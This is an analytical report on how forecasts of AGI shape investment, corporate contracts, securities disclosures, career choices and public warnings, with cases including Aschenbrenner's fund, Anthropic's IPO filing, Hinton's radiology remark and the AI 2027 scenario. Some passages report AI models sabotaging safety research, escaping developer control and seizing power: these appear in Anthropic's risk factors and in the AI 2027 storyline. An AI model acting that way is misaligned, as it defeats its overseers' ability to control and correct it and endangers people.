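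Research on AI funding contains more argument than measurement. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how entrepreneurs, academics and charities in 2023 had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI to get money, and how funders who feared being left behind changed their strategies. If this is right, a general expectation about AI can redirect money even when nobody involved believes a particular forecast. The paper doesn't measure how much money moved.

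Belsunces Gonçalves argues that vagueness helps companies raise money, because investors with different hopes can all back the same broad promise, and its promoters can reinterpret it after a disappointment. But in the nanotechnology cases described earlier, vague promises put companies off. The difference may be that a manufacturer needs to know what to build, while an early investor can profit if someone else later pays more for the shares.

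### An essay and a fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He reached this date by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimated that bigger computers and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year to the effective computing power behind the best models. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that could use tools and work for longer. Between 2019 and 2023, he wrote, these trends had taken OpenAI's models from roughly a preschooler's ability to a clever high-school student's, and he expected a similar jump in the next four years.

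Aschenbrenner's essays combined several purposes that forecasts had served for different people in the 1980s. He warned that the laboratories' security was too weak and that nobody yet knew how to control machines much smarter than people. He also claimed that there was a race with China. His forecasts of company spending, including a single computing cluster costing more than $1 trillion by 2030, were the kind an investor can act on.

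Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote on the website for his Situational Awareness essays that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion. It had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained about 6%. The fund mostly held shares in companies that stood to gain from AI development, such as chipmakers and electricity suppliers.

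The four named backers had committed before the essays appeared, so publication can't have persuaded them, although Aschenbrenner may well have made the same argument to them in private. For later investors, the essays served as a free, very detailed prospectus. Traders usually keep a good idea secret until they have bought the shares, but Aschenbrenner gained from spreading his because he needed clients and because any shares he already held would rise if others came to agree with him.

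The fund's returns are weak evidence for his predicted date. Six months is a short record, and shares in chip and power companies rise when companies spend heavily on data centres, whether or not those data centres ever produce an automated researcher. The fund was betting mainly on that spending, which depended on what the big technology companies believed.

### A contract that had to define AGI

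Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on what AGI was, which Aschenbrenner's clients never had to do. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. OpenAI was then a non-profit controlling a company that capped its investors' profits, and it excluded AGI from the licence. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board would decide when the company had built such a system.

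The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the non-profit's control. An early payoff is normally worth more to an investor, but under this clause, the sooner OpenAI reached AGI, the sooner Microsoft would lose access to its newest models. OpenAI also told investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Microsoft invested anyway, and later put in many billions more. It may have thought that AGI was far off, that products short of AGI would repay the investment, or that it could renegotiate in time.

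The charter's definition doesn't say which work counts as economically valuable or how to measure whether a machine outperforms people at it. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, which would get its return before it lost its licence. But the new definition depended on earnings instead of ability, so a machine that outperformed people at most work might miss the threshold if competition kept its price low, while a narrower but very profitable one might reach it.

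OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. An independent panel of experts would now have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if the panel confirmed AGI earlier, but OpenAI would still stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI.

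In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft also replaced AGI with a calendar date as the event that ends OpenAI's payments. The payments would run until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI's technology made, up to a total limit, and Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The heads of both companies had talked publicly about AGI for years, but once billions of dollars depended on whether it had arrived, their lawyers preferred a date that nobody could dispute.

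### What the law lets a company forecast

American law forbids companies from deceiving investors, in private deals as well as on the stock market, but a failed forecast is not necessarily a deception. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a company's offering documents isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out certain facts made the opinion misleading to a reasonable investor.

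In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress gave extra legal protection, known as a "safe harbour", to forward-looking statements such as revenue projections and plans for future products. Investors who sue over such a statement generally lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove the speaker actually knew it was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can still bring a case.

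The safe harbour covers only companies that already report to the SEC, which leaves out most start-ups. It also excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. IPOs carry a further risk for the company because buyers can sue without proving that it meant to deceive them if there is an important false statement in the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before the sale.

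Companies selling shares for the first time rely on a doctrine, developed by judges, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast that proves wrong. A well-known example is the prospectus for the bonds that paid for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. It said the casino should earn enough to cover its debts, but the casino did not. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected the bondholders' suit because the prospectus had also warned them at length about the risks. A company that puts a bold forecast in its prospectus therefore has a strong legal reason to include detailed warnings with it.

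Regulators have punished several companies for false claims about AI, which they call "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misdescribed their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how much human help its AI needed to take orders at drive-through restaurants. A few months later federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand.

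All of these cases concerned what a product was doing at the time. Investigators could count the orders that people handled, but they can't check a forecast for 2030 until 2030, and even then they would have to show what the speaker had believed. This makes it much safer for a founder to exaggerate in a forecast than in a claim about a current product.

### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, went through this process in 2026. On 1 June it said in a short statement that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of its filing. Later that week two of its staff published a blog post about the future of AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that development was heading towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design, build and train their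 own successors. They also suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if other developers joined in. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentioned the old accusation that Anthropic practises "doom marketing", promoting its products by stressing how dangerous they are.

The timing fits the accusation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May, before the post appeared, and an earlier article in Fortune (2026) described demand for the shares as relentless. The message also combines a prediction that the models may soon improve themselves, which makes the payoff look large and near to shareholders, with talk of a slowdown, which would postpone it. *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) reports that a few weeks before the public filing, Dario Amodei,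 the chief executive, published another essay in favour of slowing down. A seller interested only in the share price would have had reason not to argue for that.

The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. On its cover page, Anthropic warns buyers that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) highlights the most important claim about future capabilities, which the company calls "closing the loop". Claude helps to run experiments, generate training data, automate evaluations and write code for its successors, and Anthropic presents this as one of its biggest structural advantages. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and worries about its dangers, calls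 self-improvement the core of the business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

In the filing, Anthropic also describes this advantage as a danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that Claude models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so misbehaving models could undermine that work or escape the company's control. The filing says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that Anthropic also concedes its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

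Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length alone doesn't mean much. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The warnings about extinction are unusual, but they could have a legal explanation, whether or not they are sincere or useful as marketing. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the filing had left out that danger, shareholders who later lost money could have argued that Anthropic hid something its chief executive believed.

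Readers disagreed about the tone of the disclosures. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought they played down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. If Mowshowitz is right, the company's advisers expected fear to put buyers off, which would count against the theory that predictions of doom help sell shares.

When the filing came out, Ortutay and Condon wrote that the offering could raise as much as $100 billion. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion earlier in the year, and reports now put its likely value at $1.5 trillion, or possibly $2 trillion.

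### Do investors just follow the revenue?

Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares simply because so many customers were buying its product. The company took in $16.3 billion between January and June 2026, more than thirteen times its revenue for the same months of 2025, according to TechSpot. The investors whose reactions appear in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) argued about ordinary business questions. Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures made cases for and against a very high price without mentioning AGI. He based the case for it on fast growth, high margins and an operating profit, and the case against it on the company's promise to pay $637 billion for computing while its customers were free to leave.

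Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI also suggests that revenue matters more to investors than a company's vision of AI. Both companies say they are building extremely powerful AI, so their visions can't explain much of the difference in demand for their shares. In June 2026, Fortune put Anthropic's valuation near $1 trillion and OpenAI's at $852 billion. It cited reports that OpenAI had weaker finances and that fewer people wanted to buy its shares from existing holders.

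But the reported valuations assumed far more revenue than Anthropic had. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The lower of the two reported valuations, $1.5 trillion, was about 22 times that yearly rate. For a buyer at that price to earn 10% a year for five years, the company must then be worth about $2.4 trillion. If investors value it at ten times revenue by that time, it needs about $240 billion a year, three and a half times the present rate. At five times revenue, it needs more than $480 billion. For comparison, the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, estimates all business spending on software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year.

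Forecasting revenue growth from $68 billion to those figures requires an assumption about what the models will be able to do, even if the investor never mentions one. The company's own spending also depends on a capability forecast. By early November its commitments for computing had reached $895.4 billion, and some of its contracts require minimum payments however little it uses. Mills notes that Anthropic underestimated its needs in the past, and that overestimating them would leave it paying for idle machines.

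Current profit can't explain a price of $1.5 trillion either. Rijo reports that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. A full year at the second quarter's profit would bring in about $3.9 billion, less than 0.3% of that price. Slower growth did seem to matter a little. Mowshowitz reports that prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by about 4% on the third-quarter news, though traders had already expected some of it.

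Before a company has revenue, investors have little to judge it by except its forecasts and the people making them. In April 2023, when Anthropic was two years old and sold very little, the news site TechCrunch published parts of its pitch to investors. Anthropic wanted up to $5 billion over two years, and it told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This prediction gave investors a reason not to wait. Anthropic's models did very well, but Fried describes growing competition and cheaper alternatives that are improving, so the prediction that nobody could catch up looks wrong.

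Safe Superintelligence is harder to explain if only revenue counts. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe machine far more capable than people. With nothing to sell, it raised $1 billion within about three months, and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. By contrast, van Balen and colleagues found that disruptive visions attracted small, cautious investments. But Sutskever had helped to make some of the field's most important discoveries, and among the Israeli start-ups they studied, a record of achievement was associated with larger investments. His backers may have been investing in the vision or in Sutskever himself, much as the Rockefeller Foundation took the Dartmouth proposal on thinking machines seriously because Shannon's name was on it.

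## How do predictions draw people into AI work or keep them out of other work?

The investors behind Safe Superintelligence can spread their money over dozens of companies, but each researcher who works there has only one career and can lose years of it if a forecast is wrong.

A student who expects AI to transform the world in about 2060 can finish a doctorate, spend ten years in another job and still have time to influence what happens. If she expects it in 2030, she may still be writing her thesis at the time. A near date makes this year's work seem more important and long preparation harder to justify. Besides a salary, it lets an AI laboratory offer recruits a part in a historic event, which a bank can't offer even if it pays more.

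### How OpenAI recruited

Elon Musk's dispute with his fellow OpenAI founders made public the best record of a laboratory's early recruiting. Musk sued the company, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) report that a jury sided with OpenAI and that he plans to appeal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, compiled by a member of the forum LessWrong, collects emails from the court documents and OpenAI's blog. The collection is incomplete because each side chose emails to support its case.

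In May 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that AI development almost certainly could not be stopped, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He did not predict when AI would be developed. He thought the two of them could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers.

The public announcement that December included no predicted date either. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, he admitted that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low, and hoped that the best people would care more about the goal and the non-profit structure, which would spread the benefits of AI widely.

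Pay still mattered a great deal. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had recruited. He believed the mission motivated them all, but he wanted to raise their pay anyway. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding member's $175,000 salary and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

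By February 2016 OpenAI was offering new staff $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in unvested stock, and worried about the pay cut. Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher at Google, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. He told OpenAI that money wasn't his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house.

Anyone who accepted such a pay cut must have valued something else about OpenAI at several hundred thousand dollars a year, and the emails mention several possibilities. Sutskever wrote that publishing all of the research was the right short-term strategy for recruitment. Researchers also wanted to work with one another, and Musk was ready to telephone anyone who hesitated. Computing power became an attraction too. Sutskever explained in 2017 that university laboratories used to be able to compete with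 Google because a large cluster only let Google run more experiments at once. Laboratories could now, he wrote, combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could manage. A researcher who wanted to run the biggest experiments therefore had a reason to join a rich laboratory, whatever she believed about AGI.

Predictions with near dates appear in the emails mostly in messages to or about people with money. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, then OpenAI's main backer, that within three years AI should solve robotics completely, prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. He thought that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". In the same email he asked for about eight times as many chips and an increase in staff from 55 to 200. In January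 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote under the heading of fundraising that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might come within ten years. On recruitment, he wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay, and he called the moral high ground its biggest tool.

In the surviving correspondence, dates come up with investors and donors, while the pitch to recruits is about a mission. The founders may well have discussed dates in interviews, which left no record. Musk also used a forecast to motivate people who had already joined. In February 2016 he told the founders that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that he wanted a "high sense of urgency". He said he found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Sutskever replied that they still lacked key ideas.

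OpenAI soon needed more than its mission and a salary to attract staff. It set up its capped-profit company in 2019 partly so that it could offer them shares like a start-up's, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that the founders had earlier decided they needed a for-profit arm for the same reason. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join, and his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $7 billion. He can't have joined for that stake, because in 2015 the non-profit had no shares to give him. Later recruits did get shares, so if they believed AGI was near, that belief also affected how much they expected to earn.

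### Careers planned around a date

Some career advisers openly tie job choices to AI timelines. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involve helping AGI go well. The charity asked readers to check whether their actions matched their own best guess about timelines. It supported the view that AGI could plausibly come within several years by citing forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI models, a review of the arguments, and the opinions of insiders at the top AI companies, which were also hiring. The charity's second premise was that people have a chance to influence AGI now, before governments and companies settle the laws and norms.

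80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* varies its advice by career stage. It advises beginners to look for an entry-level job or fellowship straight away, or to spend one to three years building a useful skill. It suggests that people who can't switch now donate, spread clear thinking about the issue or prepare to switch later. A careers guide that expected AGI in the 2050s would be unlikely to limit a beginner's preparation to three years.

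Todd, the charity's co-founder, set out the reasoning more fully in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He considers three scenarios. AI companies may automate AI research within a couple of years, with AGI following by about 2030. Shortages of computing power may delay the automation of AI research to the early 2030s. Or current methods may stop producing gains, and progress could plateau for several decades.

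Work aimed at the earliest scenario may do the most good because few people are prepared for it, but people also become more useful with time. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through a government could help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concludes that young people should mostly aim at the medium scenario, while established people can concentrate on the early one.

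Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where the two curves cross. More exactly, it is when a year's percentage growth in a person's usefulness no longer makes up for that year's percentage fall in the value of the opportunity. Suppose the value of the work falls by 20% a year. A student whose abilities grow by 30% a year gains by waiting, since 1.3 times 0.8 is 1.04. Once her growth slows to 20% a year, the product is 0.96 and she does better to start.

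The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people worried about AI have leaned too far towards early dates. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, he argues that nobody should hold short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much and most of them are individually unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives 2028 as the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. But he puts only a 27% chance on its arriving by then, his median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the pace of science. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

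Ord gives the example of a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He used to believe it was too late to start another one. But he puts the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. By the same arithmetic, a five-year project that would do twice as much good as the best quick one is still better, by 1.6 to 1. For someone who puts the chance at one in two, the two projects would have equal expected value.

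Ord also notes that AI safety work is more valuable now because so few people do it, and he thinks this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will remain their best about half the time once these factors are included.

Ord therefore wants a spread of work across the whole community, with governments and universities doing more to prepare for an early arrival and people who already work on AI risk starting more slow projects, such as new research fields, organisations and doctorates. Slow projects can also grow. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has grown to more than 10,000 members since Ord co-founded it in 2009. One reply is that work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes late, while slow work is wasted if AI comes early. Technical research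 often does stay useful, but a campaign built around the current president is less likely to.

A further objection is that a mistaken prediction does more harm to the people who act on it than to the person who made it. A forecaster whose date passes can publish another, but a student who left university because she expected AGI by 2027 can't easily get those years back if it comes in 2045. *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*, the page for an online event, describes an argument by Luke Drago, one of the speakers, that students should pass up traditional prestigious careers because of AI. Such careers are often hard to join late. A charity that advises thousands of people can accept that its advice will fail some of them if it does enough good on average, but each of those people takes the risk only once.

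Todd tells most people not to act as if the next three years were their only chance, but he adds that people can also lose by waiting. His charity issued a small call to work on AI in about 2016, and he says that people who followed it are now often senior in laboratories, governments and charities. He almost wishes he had followed it himself. But the people he can name are the ones who succeeded, and we don't know how many others tried.

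### Hinton and the radiologists

People also use forecasts to warn others away from certain work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

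The economist Joshua Gans was present when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read scans and advised that we stop training radiologists. Gans remembers extraordinary confidence and no objection from the other AI researchers on stage, though *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* reads the remark as offhand. Gans separates the prediction, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice, which also depended on how hospitals, regulators and insurers work.

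In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020), 49% of the 484 students surveyed said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. That figure probably overstates how many students AI turned away from the specialty. When 48 students in *Western Australian medical students’ attitudes towards artificial intelligence in healthcare* explained their answers to a similar question, 22 said they didn't want to be radiologists anyway. Students in *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a Spanish survey, were asked more directly whether they would change their choice of specialty because of AI. About 10% said yes, 34% perhaps and 57% no.

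*Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology* surveyed students at 32 American medical schools and found that one-sixth of those who would have ranked radiology first did not do so because of AI. In Canada, most students interested in radiology did not expect AI to replace radiologists. Radiology Business' *Rise of AI keeping some medical students away from radiology* quotes the researchers' explanation that students feared "displacement", in which more efficient radiologists leave fewer jobs for newcomers.

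These surveys record what students believed had influenced them, and their published results don't separate Hinton's remark from everything else students had heard about AI. Interest in radiology was also falling before he spoke. *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Diagnostic Radiology*, a Canadian study from 2017, describes a steady decline in first-choice applicants over the previous decade. The company Marit Health writes on its blog that students believed Hinton's prediction and stopped applying, which caused today's shortage of radiologists. But it puts the low point in American applications in 2015, a year before the prediction.

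Growing demand explains the shortage better. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, while caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Despite Hinton's advice, training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

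Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, worries that talk of replacement could still make the shortage worse by discouraging students. She also says radiology is one of the most competitive specialties. As long as programmes have more applicants than places, discouraging some students doesn't reduce the number of new radiologists. AI also seems to matter less to recent students. The radiology vendor RT Medical describes a new survey of 401 Canadian students and residents in which only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in how they ranked the specialty.

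Hinton has since narrowed his claim. *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) quotes part of an email to the New York Times in which he said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower forecast has done better. Mousa notes that by 2017 one program could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. However, as of September 2025, the performance of such programs could drop by up to 20 percentage points when tested on another hospital's images. The narrower claim also doesn't support the original advice. In a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, so a machine that read every scan would have left them most of their work.

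### Who still studies computing?

Predictions that AI would write most software gave students a similar reason to avoid computing degrees, and enrolment has fallen. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of responding departments reported lower undergraduate enrolment. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that computer science enrolment at the University of California fell 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025.

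These figures show only that the decline came at about the same time as the predictions. The best-known prediction, Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, came in March 2025, three months after applications to the University of California had closed for that autumn. Students had heard earlier forecasts, but since late 2022 they had also been using chatbots that wrote code. Technology companies began large layoffs at about the same time, after a long hiring boom, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1% in 2023. Students who read about the layoffs had a good reason to choose another subject even if they didn't believe any forecast.

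At the University of California, computing enrolment fell except at the San Diego campus, which had just opened a degree in AI. Some students may have responded to the predictions by moving closer to AI instead of leaving computing, but one campus is too little evidence to tell how many.

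## Why do people who fear AI publish dates?

Hinton's forecast about radiologists missed its date because the machines could not do the whole job. A warning can also miss its date because people listened to it. Anyone who publishes a date for a disaster they want to prevent hopes to be wrong, but if the disaster doesn't happen by then, many people will remember only that the forecast was wrong.

### Warnings that worked and warnings that were wrong

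In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas defended people who warn of disaster. He argued that modern technology can threaten humanity's survival, and that in such cases we should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. People raise an alarm to prevent the disaster, so he thought it unjust to mock them when things turn out well. But if the absence of a disaster never counts against an alarmist, it is hard to see what would, and somebody can imagine a route to catastrophe for almost any new technology.

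Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who builds on Jonas, argues in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) that people ignore warnings they accept as true because they know about the danger without believing it will happen. As long as a disaster is one possibility among many, people always have something more pressing to do. Dupuy recommends treating the disaster as a fixed future event and working back from it to what we must do now. The logical problem is that if people then prevent the disaster, the forecast that moved them was false. Dupuy's solution is to keep some chance that prevention will fail, much as nuclear deterrence relies on the chance that a crisis escalates out of control.

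Dupuy discusses the prophet Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They repented, God spared the city, and Jonah was furious. The deadline gave his listeners a date to plan around, but it also set the day he would look like a false prophet if the city survived.

People have had the same argument about the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers warned that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little broke when the date changed, and many people decided that consultants had invented the problem.

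They were wrong about that, because engineers could test for the fault before midnight by setting the clocks on test machines forward and watching programs fail. Some of the faults the engineers missed did harm. One caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

It is harder to say whether people needed to spend so much. The best evidence comes from countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which prepared late or lightly and had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin used comparisons like these to argue that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old software and benefited from fixes that American suppliers had already made to products everyone used. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the engineers were right about the fault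 and that the worst forecasts of its consequences were exaggerated.

Only the first of these methods is much use for judging warnings about AI. An AI takeover would affect every country, so none could serve as a comparison. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, believers will credit the slowdown and sceptics will say there was never any danger. Useful evidence has to come earlier, from tests of whether AI speeds up AI research or acts against its makers' wishes, and from forecasts about the steps that would lead to a disaster.

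### Two warnings without a date

The two best-known warnings of 2023 contained no timeline. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No major laboratory announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

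Nobody can show that an undated warning got its timing wrong. Leaving out the date also let people who would have disagreed about a timeline sign the extinction statement together. But a minister who accepted all of the statement couldn't tell from it whether to act that year or leave the matter to her successor.

### The scenario that named a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI agents get steadily better at programming, and early in 2027 China steals the leading American company's best model. By the end of that year, AI has taken over AI research and made itself far better than people at every mental task. The company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety work, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

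The story then has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, AI controls nearly everything by 2030 and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the American AI stays under human control, but a few dozen technology leaders and officials end up with most of the power. Eli Lifland, another author, explained the second ending in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team wanted to work out what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

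Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the AI 2027 website that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that few people had tried to describe an AI takeover step by step, and that a concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute. He also thought that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that more people finish it. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

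These aims are compatible up to a point, since a writer can choose the content for accuracy and the style for effect. But the detail that makes a story gripping also makes it less likely to come true. Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would have the goals it has in the story, and that is only one detail among hundreds. He says the team tried to get the most important points right and filled in the rest knowing much of it was unlikely.

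### The title and the medians

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than its team's median forecasts for AGI when it was published. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was 2027 when the project began but had moved to 2028 by then, and other members of the team had later medians. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that things would go that fast or faster.

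The AI Futures Project later collected its members' past estimates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, when work on the scenario began | 2027 | 2038 |
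| April 2025, when they published it | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The post was a reply to press coverage in January 2026, when newspapers noticed that the group's dates had moved. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything. In the group's scenario, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, so readers would conclude that the disaster had slipped by more than six years. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared an old most-likely year with a new median-based figure, and had credited Kokotajlo with numbers from Lifland's version of the model. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had slipped by about two and a half years. The group conceded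 that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most-likely years very prominently.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, the two men moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, mostly because AI agents had improved at programming faster than they expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, went much further. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now thought a company would probably have an AI better than its whole human research staff during 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before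 2029.

A reader who dismissed the scenario in January because it had been "delayed" would have had to reconsider by November, although the AI Futures Project itself judged that real progress had been somewhat slower than in the story.

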